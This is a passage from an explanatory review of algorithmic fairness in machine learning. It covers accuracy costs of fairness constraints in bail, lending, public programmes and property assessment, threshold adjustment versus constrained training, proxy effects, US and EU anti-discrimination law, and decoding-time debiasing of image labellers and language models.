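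Even without perfect prediction, a constraint does not reduce accuracy if the most accurate rule already satisfies it. Menon and Williamson show that this is more likely when the features that predict the outcome carry little information about the protected attribute. Equal base rates do not guarantee it, because two groups can have the same average risk while one has more people at the extremes. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that a single cut-off then produces different results for the two groups.

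They also measured the loss from each constraint on real data, using 3,377 Black and white defendants from Broward County, Florida, the source of the COMPAS dispute. They trained their own risk model, fixed the share of defendants detained at 30%, and compared the safest unconstrained rule with the safest rule under each fairness constraint. The unconstrained rule detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among defendants who did not later commit a violent crime, it detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

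| Constraint | Detainees the safest rule would release | Added violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among defendants with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

These harms are substantial, and they fall on additional crime victims and on lower-risk defendants who go to jail in place of higher-risk ones.

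### Models that fall short of the best rule

The theory so far starts from the best possible rule, so it implies that a constraint can never raise accuracy. But trained models fall short of that rule in different ways.

The imperfect lender with equal precision from the first section refuses 32 people in group B who would repay and approves 32 who would default. Another model might refuse 12 who would repay and approve 52 who would default. It also makes 64 mistakes in group B, but it accepts 50% of the group instead of 40%, which halves the acceptance gap without reducing accuracy. Researchers use the term model multiplicity for cases like this, where many models are about equally accurate but disagree about individuals. A lender may not be able to tell which of them is the most accurate, since an accuracy of 79% measured on 1,000 applicants has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points.

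Multiplicity matters in discrimination law, where a court may ask whether a company could have achieved its goal with less inequality. Wilms and Heitz suggest using their frontier to answer this. Locating it requires only the distribution of repayment probabilities in each group, which is easier to estimate than an accurate probability for every applicant. A company whose model lies well inside the frontier could in principle have achieved more of its goal with less inequality, but it can't learn from the frontier how to train the better model.

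The frontier can also move, because it depends on what the lender knows about applicants. Suppose 40% of each group would repay. Files in group A are detailed enough to sort applicants into one half with a 70% chance of repaying and another half with a 10% chance. Files in group B contain too little information to tell applicants apart, so the lender estimates a 40% chance for each of them. The most accurate rule approves half of group A and nobody in group B, although the groups are equally creditworthy. It correctly classifies 80% of group A and 60% of group B.

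With these files, equal opportunity would force the lender to approve people in group B who will probably default or to refuse people in group A who will probably repay. If group B's files were as detailed as group A's, accuracy in group B would rise to 80% and the gap would disappear. Training on too few examples from one group causes a similar problem. A lender in this position should look into getting better data before it accepts the loss of accuracy from a constraint.

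### When the records are wrong

All these calculations treat the recorded outcomes as true. Suppose instead that 240 people in group B (60%, the same share as in group A) would repay, but the lender's records wrongly list 80 of them as defaulters. A model that reproduces the records perfectly approves 160 people in group B. Its measured accuracy is 100%, but its true accuracy is 92%, because it refuses 80 people who would repay.

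Demographic parity makes the lender approve 80 more people in group B. If they are the 80 wrongly recorded as defaulters, measured accuracy falls to 92% while true accuracy rises to 100%. If the lender instead picks 80 at random from the 240 recorded defaulters, only about 27 will repay, and true accuracy falls to 89%. The constraint improves true accuracy only if more than half of the newly approved people would repay.

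Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove that under certain conditions a constraint leads the learner back to the truly best rule. They assume that this rule approves the same share of both groups and makes mistakes equally often in each, so true base rates are equal. In their illustration, two-thirds of the people in group B whom the best rule would approve have good outcomes, but a random two-thirds of the group's good outcomes are missing from the training data. For every nine people the rule would approve, the data then contain two good outcomes and three bad ones, instead of six and three. A model trained for accuracy therefore rejects everyone in group B.

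Equal opportunity blocks this solution, because a model that rejects all the good candidates in group B would also have to reject all those in group A, which causes many errors when group A is large. The best rule still satisfies the constraint on the damaged data, since random losses don't change the share of the remaining good candidates that it approves. The learner therefore recovers the best rule if it has unlimited data, the labels aren't too noisy and group A is large enough.

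Other constraints are less reliable. On the same damaged data, the best rule appears to accept 42% of group B instead of 50%, so demographic parity would exclude it. Equalized odds works when good outcomes are missing, but it can fail when they are mislabelled as bad, because every mislabelled person the rule approves counts as a false positive.

Equal opportunity can also fail to correct errors in the records. In the lending example, the model that reproduces the records approves every recorded repayer in both groups, so it already satisfies the constraint. Unlike the random errors in Blum and Stangl's analysis, the lender's errors are predictable from the applicants' files, so a model can learn them as if they were facts about creditworthiness.

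The lender can't tell from its records whether 160 people in group B would repay and the records are right, or 240 would repay and 80 records are wrong. The files and recorded outcomes are the same in both cases, so every accuracy figure or calibration test based on them gives the same result. Demographic parity lowers true accuracy by 8 points in the first case and can raise it by 8 in the second.

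Blum and Stangl avoid this problem by assuming equal base rates. They note that the assumption is sometimes realistic, because for some alleged crimes, arrest rates differ greatly between groups that offend at similar rates. In general, the evidence has to come from outside the data set, such as from rechecking a random sample of accounts. Researchers can also add bias to data they trust, as *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) does to test whether a constraint recovers the best rule.

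The same doubt applies to the Broward County figures, because they measure violent crime by arrests. If police are more likely to arrest Black offenders than white ones for the same conduct, the true loss in public safety is probably smaller than the table suggests.

### Public programmes and property taxes

The first large set of field results pointed to very small costs. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied four settings in which an organisation could help only a limited number of people or projects:

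- mental health outreach to 500 people at risk of returning to jail in Johnson County, Kansas
- safety inspections of apartment buildings in San Jose, California
- support for the 10,000 students most likely to drop out of school in San Salvador
- advice for 1,000 school fundraising projects on the website DonorsChoose.

The fourth setting was a hypothetical programme built on public data, while the others came from work with government agencies. In each setting, the study measured precision and used equal opportunity as the test of fairness, which requires the programme to reach the same share of needy cases in every group. The study chose group-specific cut-offs using one period's data and tested them on data from a later period.

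Without adjustment, the models chosen for the jail programme reached a 40–100% larger share of the white people who would return to jail than of the Black people who would. Adjusting the cut-offs made the two shares nearly equal. Across all four settings, precision changed by no more than 1 percentage point, and none of the changes was statistically significant (p-values from 0.47 to 0.84). Model multiplicity would not have solved the problem here, because every one of the large range of models tried in the first test on the jail data had a significant disparity before adjustment.

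The loss formula helps explain why these losses are small. When the number of places is fixed, moving a place from a person in one group to a person in another lowers the expected number of people in need who are reached by only the difference between the two people's probabilities of needing help. If 50 of 500 places go to people whose probability is 5 points lower, the programme reaches on average 2.5 fewer people in need, and precision falls by half a percentage point. Rodolfa and colleagues suspect that the loss would grow with more places, because the programme would have to move its cut-offs further to close the same gap, but they found no such effect in their jail data at any list length they tried. They also expect larger losses where a model predicts much worse for one group, as in the example with thin files.

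Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, studied property taxes using 26 million home sales from 2018 to 2023 in 2,844 of the 3,007 US counties. Counties tax homes in proportion to their estimated market value. The estimates are regressive if owners of cheap homes pay a larger percentage of their home's real value in tax than owners of expensive homes do. By one standard measure, 98% of counties had regressive estimates.

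Much unfairness comes from missing information. Suppose an assessor knows only the size of two houses, one worth $100,000 and the other $300,000, and values both at $200,000. Under a 1% tax on the assessed value, the first owner pays 2% of the house's real value and the second pays 0.67%. If data about the neighbourhood change the estimates to $120,000 and $280,000, the owners pay 1.2% and 0.93%. The valuations are now both more accurate and fairer.

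Smith and colleagues tested this in two experiments. In both, they trained models on a county's past sales and evaluated them on its most recent year. In the first, they compared models that used three features of a home with models that used up to 12 more. In the second, they started from the county's existing valuations and added public census data about the neighbourhood, such as income, education and unemployment, leaving out states that cap annual increases in valuations.

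| Added data | Counties tested | Significant change in both accuracy and fairness | Both improved | Trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More features of the home | 2,059 | 908 | 907 | 1 |
| Census data on the neighbourhood | 1,619 | 238 | 229 | 9 |

The census data improved both accuracy and fairness far more often than it improved one at the expense of the other, though in most counties it did not significantly change both. More accurate valuations are not always fairer. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed against their valuations four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth. Successful appeals correct real errors, but mostly for the rich, so they can make valuations both more accurate and more regressive.

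The study doesn't contradict the theory, because Smith and colleagues added information and never imposed a fairness constraint. Most counties were using crude methods that could be improved a lot, but an assessor who already had excellent data might well face a trade-off between accuracy and fairness. Their definition of fairness also makes a conflict less likely because, like equalized odds, it counts perfect accuracy as perfectly fair. The measure treats sale prices as homes' true values, even though homes in mostly Black neighbourhoods may sell for less because of discrimination.

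## Constraining training compared with adjusting thresholds afterwards

The most accurate rule that meets a constraint between groups usually gives each group its own cut-off. A lender could train the most accurate model it can, without constraints, and choose the cut-offs afterwards. Hardt and colleagues proposed this method, called threshold adjustment, partly because it doesn't change the training process. The best evidence suggests that on ordinary tabular data it works at least as well as most of the hundreds of methods since published to improve on it, provided the lender is allowed to use an applicant's group when deciding. Lenders often aren't allowed to, and this is a stronger reason to put the constraint into training than the prospect of better results.

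### From scores to group cut-offs

To adjust thresholds, the lender needs a sample of people who were not in the training data and whose groups and outcomes it knows. For each group, it records the true and false positive rates at every cut-off. Plotting one rate against the other gives the group's ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. Choosing between two cut-offs at random for each applicant gives rates on the straight line between their two points, so the lender can also reach points below the curve.

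It then picks one point for each group. Let $n_{g1}$ be the number of people in group $g$ who would repay and $n_{g0}$ the number who would default. With slack $\varepsilon$, equalized odds becomes

$$\min\ \sum_g\Big[n_{g1}(1-\text{TPR}_g)+n_{g0}\,\text{FPR}_g\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad |\text{TPR}_A-\text{TPR}_B|\le\varepsilon,\ \ |\text{FPR}_A-\text{FPR}_B|\le\varepsilon.$$

This is a linear program, which standard software solves easily. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) contributed the version with slack, because popular toolkits could enforce only exact equality. Demographic parity and equal opportunity each fix one rate per group, so one cut-off per group is enough, but equalized odds fixes two rates, which a single cut-off can't control separately.

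Suppose the lender's score works less well in group B. At the best cut-off, the lender approves 80% of the people who would repay in group A but only 60% in group B. It also approves 20% of those who would default in each group. For simplicity, assume that the lender's only other options are to approve everyone, approve no one, or run a lottery among these rules.

| Constraint | Group A: true / false positive rate | Group B: true / false positive rate | Mistakes |
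|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% / 20% | 60% / 20% | 232 |
| Equalized odds, 5-point slack | 65% / 16% | 60% / 20% | 277 |
| Equalized odds, exact | 60% / 20% | 60% / 20% | 304 |

For exact equality, the lender has to make its decisions as inaccurate for group A as they are for group B. It could ignore the scores of a random third of group A's applicants and approve a fifth of them by lot. This refuses 72 more people who would repay and helps nobody in group B, so threshold adjustment can level down as badly as any training method. With 5 points of slack, the lender refuses by lot just under a fifth of the people above group A's cut-off and makes 27 fewer mistakes than under exact equality. Real scores offer many more cut-offs, and Cruz and Hardt show a case where a 5-point slack removes the need for lotteries.

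The same approach can handle predictive parity, which the game between learner and auditor can't. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, fix a target precision $q$ and require each group's precision to lie within $\delta/2$ of it. If $\pi_g$ is the group's base rate, the lower limit is

$$\pi_g\text{TPR}_g\ \ge\ \Big(q-\tfrac{\delta}{2}\Big)\Big(\pi_g\text{TPR}_g+(1-\pi_g)\text{FPR}_g\Big).$$

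For a fixed $q$, this inequality is linear in the two rates, so it fits into the linear program. The algorithm tries a grid of values for $q$ and keeps the best solution. With $q=0.8$ and $\delta=0.1$, the false positive rate can be at most 50% of the true positive rate in group A and 22% in group B, where fewer people repay. On COMPAS and US income data, Jiang and Dobriban approximately met demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity at the same time, which was possible only because they allowed slack. They changed few of the original model's decisions.

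### The test with 11,000 models

Cruz and Hardt argue that two errors had made threshold adjustment look worse than it is. The first was comparing methods at different levels of slack. Researchers usually adjusted thresholds to exact equality, while the constrained models they compared with left some gap. In the lender's example, adjusting thresholds to exact equality adds 72 mistakes, while adjusting them with a 5-point slack adds 45. A constrained model that leaves a 5-point gap and adds 50 mistakes would look better than threshold adjustment to exact equality, although it is worse than threshold adjustment at the same slack.

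The second error was to compare methods built on different underlying models, so that a better model could be mistaken for a better way of enforcing fairness. Cruz and Hardt correct for this with "unprocessing". They take a model trained with a constraint and choose the group cut-offs that maximise its accuracy, without any constraint. The resulting accuracy measures how good the model's scores are. Suppose a constrained model is 78% accurate with a 3-point gap, and an ordinary model is 80% accurate with a 20-point gap. Neither is better on both counts. If unprocessing raises the constrained model's accuracy only to 79%, the ordinary model has the better scores, and it will probably still be more accurate once its cut-offs are adjusted to bring the gap down to 3 points.

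The comparison used six data sets. Five came from the American Community Survey, with 0.6 to 2.3 million records each, and were used to predict income, commuting time, public health insurance, changes of address and employment. The sixth was a survey of medical spending. Race was the protected attribute in the American Community Survey tasks, usually with four groups. Varying the groups and models produced 11 scenarios in all.

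In each scenario they trained 1,000 models, using 20 methods with 50 randomly chosen settings each. The methods included four ordinary learners (boosted decision trees, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression), two ways of altering the data before training, and three training-time methods, among them exponentiated gradient and grid search. They unprocessed every model and picked the one with the highest accuracy on validation data, ignoring fairness. They then adjusted that model's thresholds to every level of slack, in steps of one percentage point, and compared the results with all 1,000 original models on test data.

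In all 11 scenarios, the adjusted model matched or beat every other model at every level of fairness, within the margin of error. The result was the same with only two groups, though the problem was easier. On the income data, the most accurate model's largest equalized-odds gap was 38 points with four racial groups and 16 with two.

On three of the five census tasks, though, the most accurate model was trained with the help of a fairness method: grid search for changes of address, and a data-stage method for commuting time and employment. Cruz and Hardt infer that these methods had produced better scores, which then improved the results of adjusting thresholds. One possible reason is computing time, since exponentiated gradient took about ten times as long to train as the plain boosted trees it was built on. Fairness methods may also help a model learn from noisy labels or from people in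 rare subgroups. Developers who want the best scores therefore have reason to try some of these methods, but they don't need them to close the gap.

The experiments used only tabular survey data and tested only constraints on error rates. They also assumed that the decision maker knows each person's group. A theorem by Hardt and colleagues explains why thresholds did so well under these conditions. If a score is close to the true probability, adjusting it gives nearly the best possible fair rule, and boosted trees probably produce such scores on large tables.

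### When the scores lack the necessary information

*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) constructs cases in which threshold adjustment fails badly. Suppose half of all applicants would repay. Group membership alone predicts repayment correctly for 95% of them, and a credit check, equally accurate in both groups, does so for 90%. When the two disagree, group membership is more likely to be right. The most accurate yes-or-no rule therefore approves everyone in one group and nobody in the other.

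Someone who receives only those decisions can't make them both fair and accurate. The decisions reveal only each applicant's group, so the only way to satisfy equalized odds is to give both groups the same chance of approval, which is no more accurate than a coin flip. Following the credit check would have satisfied equalized odds with 90% accuracy.

Keeping the probabilities solves this particular problem. In the favoured group, people who pass the credit check have a 99% chance of repaying and those who fail it have a 68% chance. In the other group, the figures are 32% and 1%. A cut-off of 80% for the favoured group and 20% for the other approves exactly the people who pass. A developer who plans to adjust a model later should therefore store its probabilities, since its decisions alone may not be enough to make the adjustment.

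Probabilities don't help if the model is too simple to use both pieces of information. A model limited to one feature would use the group and ignore the credit check, so its scores would be as uninformative as its decisions. With constrained training, it would use the credit check instead. Woodworth and colleagues conclude that accurate and fair prediction in general requires a constraint during training. They propose training on half the data under an approximate constraint and using the other half to correct the remaining gap. Cruz and Hardt reply that such cases did not arise in their data. That is plausible for boosted trees trained on millions of records, but less so for a short scorecard or a small sample.

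### Comparisons from 2026

Newer studies go beyond large tables and yes-or-no outcomes. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, 2026) trains a network so that adjusting its thresholds afterwards works well. Suppose exact demographic parity would raise group A's cut-off from 0.5 to 0.6. If the lender allows a small gap in approval rates, the cut-off drops slightly, and people just under 0.6 are approved again first. Approving someone with a 59% chance of repaying, rather than rejecting them, adds 0.18 expected correct decisions, while approving someone with a 51% chance adds only 0.02. Allowing a small gap therefore recovers more accuracy if many of group A's scores lie just under 0.6.

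Sakata and Fukuchi add a term to the training loss that pushes scores between the ordinary cut-off and the exact-parity cut-off towards the exact-parity one. A second term keeps the predictions accurate. The developer trains the model once and can then choose any slack. The table compares the method with ordinary thresholds and with two training-time methods that need a new model for every level of fairness. Each figure is the area covered by a method's trade-off curve, averaged over five runs, and higher is better.

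| Data | Ordinary thresholds | Trained for thresholds | EPO (training-time) | FairBiNN (training-time) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity photographs | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Photographs of faces (UTKFace) | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| US incomes | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| COMPAS | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

Ordinary thresholds beat both training-time methods on the US income data, in line with Cruz and Hardt, but did worse than at least one of them on each of the other three data sets. The new method scored higher than ordinary thresholds on all four. It gained most clearly on the celebrity photographs, while the differences on incomes and COMPAS were within the variation between runs. FairBiNN covered the most area on two data sets, but at some settings it produced much worse models than the new method. These results suggest that training matters more for images, where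 a network learns its own features. The new method handles only two groups and two outcomes, and Sakata and Fukuchi have not yet extended it to equalized odds.

For decisions with more than two outcomes, Boubekraoui and colleagues report that their version of exponentiated gradient outperformed both a data-stage method and a post-processing method. This is direct evidence for constraining training, but the post-processing method, Blackbox, was a weak comparison. It works on the classifier's predicted outcomes, so it can suffer from the loss of information in Woodworth and colleagues' first example. All three methods also used logistic regression with default settings, so nobody looked for the most accurate scores first.

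Zhang and colleagues developed a training-time method and a post-processing method from the same theory of the optimal multi-class rule. Their training-time method substantially outperformed other training-time methods, but they compared their post-processing method only with other post-processing methods, so the study doesn't show which stage is better. When they combined the two methods on two data sets, the result usually fell between those of each method alone, and the extra step rarely helped.

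Threshold methods also did well on deliberately distorted data. *Where to Intervene?* trained three kinds of classifier on noisy synthetic records that a privacy algorithm generated from four data sets. Two post-processing methods, equalized-odds correction and one that changes decisions only for people near the cut-off, gave the most stable trade-offs across privacy levels. Exponentiated gradient kept accuracy close to the unconstrained model's but reduced the gaps less. Reweighting the training data reduced gaps reliably but often lowered accuracy.

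### How threshold adjustment goes wrong in practice

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) tested Fairlearn's threshold tool in eight evaluations, in areas including criminal justice, lending, health care and education. It didn't test training-time methods, so it can't show whether constraining training works better than adjusting thresholds afterwards.

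On a set of law-school records, demographic parity reduced the gap between racial groups from more than 30 points to about 1 for each of three models. Accuracy fell by 1.0 point for a random forest, 14.8 for logistic regression and 15.9 for boosted trees. These losses cannot all be attributed to the fairness constraint, because the original models used the default cut-off, while the tool chose cut-offs that maximised balanced accuracy, which gives the rare outcome as much weight as the common one. Narla did not measure how much this change of goal would have reduced accuracy without a constraint.

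The effect of the new goal was clear in the consumer loan data, where 20% of borrowers defaulted. Boosted trees originally predicted default for under 4% of borrowers, but they flagged the lowest income quartile 2.8 times as often as the highest. After adjustment, the ratio was close to 1 because the model predicted default for about 40% of people in every quartile. An auditor who looked only at the ratio would have missed that the model now predicted default at about twice the actual rate.

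The result also depends on which records are used to fit the thresholds. The tool's documented examples fit them on the same records that trained the model, and Narla did the same. A random forest nearly memorises its training records, so its scores are far more accurate on those records than on new people. In a data set on school performance, thresholds fitted on the training records widened the random forest's gap between the sexes from 24 points to 36, while thresholds fitted on held-out records reduced it to less than 1.

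Very small groups can also dominate the results, because the gap is the difference between the highest and lowest groups. The COMPAS test set contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American. With every group included, adjustment narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 cases that started above 20 points. After Narla dropped groups with fewer than 30 test records, adjustment narrowed it in 13 of 14. But in three of the four cases where the gap was already below 5 points, adjustment made it larger.

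### Models that use the group only in training

Many organisations don't know which group a new applicant belongs to, or aren't allowed to use that information to make decisions. They can still constrain training, because the finished model doesn't need the group as an input. In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) examined what such models do instead of using the group as an input.

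If the other features fully reveal a person's group, a sufficiently flexible model can infer it and apply a separate cut-off to each group, so hiding the group only makes the model look group-blind. If they reveal nothing about the group, the model can achieve demographic parity only by accepting everyone or no one. Real data fall between these extremes, and the model then treats people according to how closely their features resemble those of each group.

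The lender's penalties from the earlier game show how this can change the order of applicants. With those penalties, the cut-off is 0.533 for someone certain to be in group A and 0.45 for someone certain to be in group B. Consider two applicants who both belong to group B:

| | First applicant | Second applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of belonging to group A | 90% | 10% |
| Cut-off | 0.525 | 0.458 |
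| Probability of repaying | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Decision without the constraint | Approved | Refused |
| Decision with the constraint | Refused | Approved |

The constraint was meant to help group B, but it takes a loan away from the first applicant and gives one to someone in the same group who is less likely to repay. Explicit group cut-offs would have approved both. They never reverse the order of two people in the same group, and a designer can choose them so that nobody in the disadvantaged group loses a favourable decision.

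Lipton and colleagues produced the same effect in a simulated hiring process. Past employers had hired on work experience alone, and men averaged 11 years of it while women averaged 5. Women also had longer hair, which had played no part in hiring. The researchers trained a model with Zafar and colleagues' covariance constraint, and it brought the hiring rates of men and women close together by rewarding long hair. The model rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience, all of whom the old rule would have hired, and accepted some less experienced men with long hair.

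They then used about 9,000 real applications, submitted over 11 years, to a master's programme in computer science at a large US university. Men's and women's admission rates were nearly equal, so the researchers relabelled a quarter of the admitted women as rejected to simulate discrimination. The available features, such as country and research interests, predicted gender only slightly better than chance. The constraint changed 43 decisions from admission to rejection, including those for five women.

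Without a constraint, the women's admission rate was 71% of the men's. The constrained model raised this to 77.6% at most. Group cut-offs reached 78.3% at the same accuracy, and almost full parity while losing less than 1 more point of accuracy. The gap is partly this large because the covariance constraint is only a rough proxy for demographic parity. But even a model trained with a better constraint could not beat the best group cut-offs, because no rule with the same acceptance rates is more accurate.

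The 2020 paper *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* further objects that an admissions model of this kind may raise women's admission rate by favouring subfields that more women have chosen in the past, such as human-computer interaction, over machine learning. This puts women who apply in machine learning at a disadvantage and gives future applicants a reason to stay out of the field. Lipton and colleagues note that developers also have a bad incentive to use features that reveal people's group, because such features make the constraint easier to satisfy even if they have no bearing on the outcome.

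Developers can adjust a model's scores after training without using data on each person's group at decision time. Zhang and colleagues' post-processing method uses a second model to estimate each person's group from their features, then uses that estimate to adjust the scores. Like a constrained model, it relies on proxies, but it does so explicitly, which makes the adjustments easier to inspect and perhaps easier to challenge in court.

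### What discrimination law allows

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment is intentional and occurs when a decision uses a protected characteristic or a proxy deliberately chosen for it. Disparate impact is the unjustified adverse effect of a rule that looks neutral. A fairness constraint usually aims to reduce disparate impact, but a developer who does this by setting a different cut-off for each group risks committing disparate treatment.

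In US employment law, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers both kinds of discrimination. A 1991 amendment forbids employers to adjust the scores of employment-related tests, or use different cut-off scores for them, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If a hiring model counts as such a test, this rules out threshold adjustment by race or sex. *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026), which deals with the allocation of scarce resources, avoids this problem by searching for the best single cut-off for everyone, but gives up the accuracy that separate cut-offs could offer at the same level of fairness.

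The legal position of constrained training is less clear. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. But the Court accepted that an employer may consider fairness to all groups while designing a test. Lipton and colleagues see constrained training as this kind of design. They also argue that a model which reconstructs the group from other features deserves no more legal trust than one that uses the group openly. A developer can reduce the legal risk by choosing between equally accurate models before deployment and leaving out features that serve mainly to reveal the group.

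Title VII still lets workers sue over disparate impact. The employer must then show that its practice is job-related and necessary for the business. Even then, it can lose if it refused an equally effective alternative that did less harm. A 2025 executive order told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but it could not change the statute, so employers still have a reason to search for models with smaller gaps between groups.

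In lending, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination on grounds that include race, sex, marital status and, with exceptions, age. A higher cut-off for one race would clearly be disparate treatment. Regulation B, which implements the act, generally stops lenders from asking about race or sex outside mortgage lending, so many lack the data to apply a fairness constraint during training. The regulation used to recognise an "effects test", under which a neutral credit practice could be unlawful because of its unequal results. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the test in April 2026, effective that July.

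The new rule neither requires nor forbids a constraint. It removes one of the main federal reasons for a lender to build one, but lenders still risk disparate treatment claims. Home loans also fall under the Fair Housing Act, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that people can bring disparate impact claims under it. No fixed amount of slack in the constraint makes a lender legally safe, and Narla notes that the credit act does not adopt the four-fifths rule.

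Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have gone further by requiring developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The state replaced the act in May 2026, before those duties took effect.

As adopted in 2024, the European Union's AI Act instead requires providers of high-risk systems, which include most credit scoring and recruitment tools, to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and to take suitable measures against them. Article 10(5) lets them process special categories of personal data, such as ethnicity, religion and health, only where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Sex and age are not special categories, so the ordinary data protection rules apply to them.

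The permission applies only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, are inadequate for the task. The provider must also secure the sensitive data, keep it from other parties, record why it was necessary, and delete it once the bias has been corrected or the retention period has ended. These conditions suit a training-time constraint, which needs people's ethnicity only during development. They are much harder to reconcile with threshold adjustment, which needs the ethnicity of every future applicant. Separate EU laws against direct discrimination are also an obstacle to setting different cut-offs by ethnicity.

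The AI Act doesn't specify which fairness definition to use or how large a deviation from it to allow. European standards bodies are drafting a standard on managing bias, prEN 18283, that should give developers more specific requirements. Under the act, a system that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, but only after a reference to the standard has been published in the EU's Official Journal. Following a draft doesn't create this presumption, so for now developers have to justify their choice of constraint themselves.

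## Constraints applied while a model produces its outputs

A lender can adjust a cut-off because its model gives each applicant a single score. A paragraph of text or a list of labels for a photograph has no such score, but developers can still constrain which output the system selects without changing the model's weights. An early method limited ratios across a whole batch of predictions. Current methods for language models act on one word at a time, so they work in a live conversation but can't control proportions across many answers.

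### Ratios across a batch of predictions

In *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017), Zhao, Wang and colleagues studied models that label photographs with an activity and the people and objects involved. Men were 33% of the cooks in the training photographs, but the trained model labelled only 16% of the cooks in new photographs as men. Researchers call this bias amplification, because the predictions are more skewed than the training data.

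Training for accuracy can cause amplification. If a photograph doesn't clearly show the cook's sex, "woman" is the better guess, and the model makes that guess every time. If half of the photographs are unclear and the model labels all the clear ones correctly, it labels 16.5% of the cooks as men, close to the measured figure. Amplification averaged 5 percentage points across activities and was larger for activities that were already heavily skewed.

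The remedy is to keep the share of men that the model predicts for each activity close to the share $b^*$ in the training data. If $M$ and $W$ are the numbers of men and women it predicts for that activity across the whole batch, the constraint is

$$b^*-0.05\ \le\ \frac{M}{M+W}\ \le\ b^*+0.05.$$

For cooking, the share of men must lie between 28% and 38%. The algorithm gives each limit a Lagrange multiplier and repeats two steps for up to 100 rounds:

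1. Give each photograph the label with the highest score after adding the current prices.
2. Count the labels, and change each price by 0.1 times the violation of its limit, but never let it fall below zero.

The lower limit for cooking is $0.28(M+W)-M\le 0$, where $M$ and $W$ are the numbers of men and women labelled as cooking. A multiplier $\lambda$ on this limit adds $0.72\lambda$ to the score for "man cooking" and subtracts $0.28\lambda$ from the score for "woman cooking", which shifts the difference by $\lambda$. With 16 men among 100 cooks, the violation is 12 and the first multiplier is 1.2. Because the scores are logarithms of probabilities, the label switches from "woman" to "man" wherever the model gave "woman" less than $e^{1.2}\approx 3.3$ times the probability of "man". If 10 photographs switch, the violation falls to 2 and the multiplier rises to 1.4.

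The table shows results on test photographs, before and after the correction. The second task was to label objects, such as forks and snowboards.

| Task | Labels outside their limits | Average amplification (points) | Recognition score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activities | 149 → 102 | 4.2 → 2.5 | 24.14 → 24.01 |
| Objects | 38 → 16 | 4.0 → 2.1 | 45.40 → 45.38 |

The loss of accuracy is tiny, probably because the method switches the labels the model was least sure about. But 102 of the 212 activities still missed their limits. The method also needs a large batch, because a single photograph has no ratio to constrain. And it assumes that new photographs resemble the training data, so it would force the model to make mistakes on an album where every cook is a woman.

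### Scoring candidate words with a judge

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Raheem (2026), in *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models*, adds a second model, the judge, which scores candidate words for fairness and fluency on scales from 0 to 1. The two scores combine into

$$\text{score}=\alpha\cdot\text{fairness}+(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{fluency},$$

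with $\alpha=0.6$ during selection. Suppose the judge gives "him" 0.3 for fairness and 0.95 for fluency, and gives "them" 1.0 and 0.8. The totals are 0.56 and 0.92, so the system writes "them".

Raheem compared three ways to use such scores. Best-of-eight picks the highest-scoring of eight candidates. In critique and revision, the judge explains what is wrong with a word and the generator tries again, up to five times. In self-audit, the generator checks its own word against eight written rules. The table gives average scores on 100 English fill-in-the-blank sentences designed to elicit stereotypes.

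| Method | GPT-4o-mini: fairness / fluency | Llama 3.2 3B: fairness / fluency |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.52 / 0.95 | 0.56 / 0.96 |
| Best-of-eight | 0.57 / 0.99 | 0.52 / 0.94 |
| Critique and revision | 0.92 / 0.99 | 0.92 / 0.98 |
| Self-audit | 0.76 / 0.99 | 0.57 / 0.92 |

Best-of-eight didn't help the small Llama model because its eight candidates were often nearly the same word. Critique and revision did best on all four models, in both Urdu and English. These gains are hard to interpret, however, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the critiques, chose between the revisions and graded the final outputs. The system had up to five attempts to produce an output that GPT-4o-mini rated highly, and no human checked the results.

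In a free-writing test with only ten prompts, critique and revision raised GPT-4o-mini's fairness score from 0.46 to about 0.65 and kept fluency above 0.78. Small models performed poorly when interrupted at every word. Llama's fluency fell to 0.14 with the selection method.

With GPT-4o-mini, critique and revision took 1.08 generator passes and 1.15 judge calls per word, compared with one generator pass for ordinary writing. Raheem also tried a quick check that sends only suspicious words to the judge. It flagged 13% of GPT-4o-mini's words and cut judge calls to 0.51 per word, but the check needs a generator pass, so the combined number of passes and calls rose from 2.23 to 2.72 per word.

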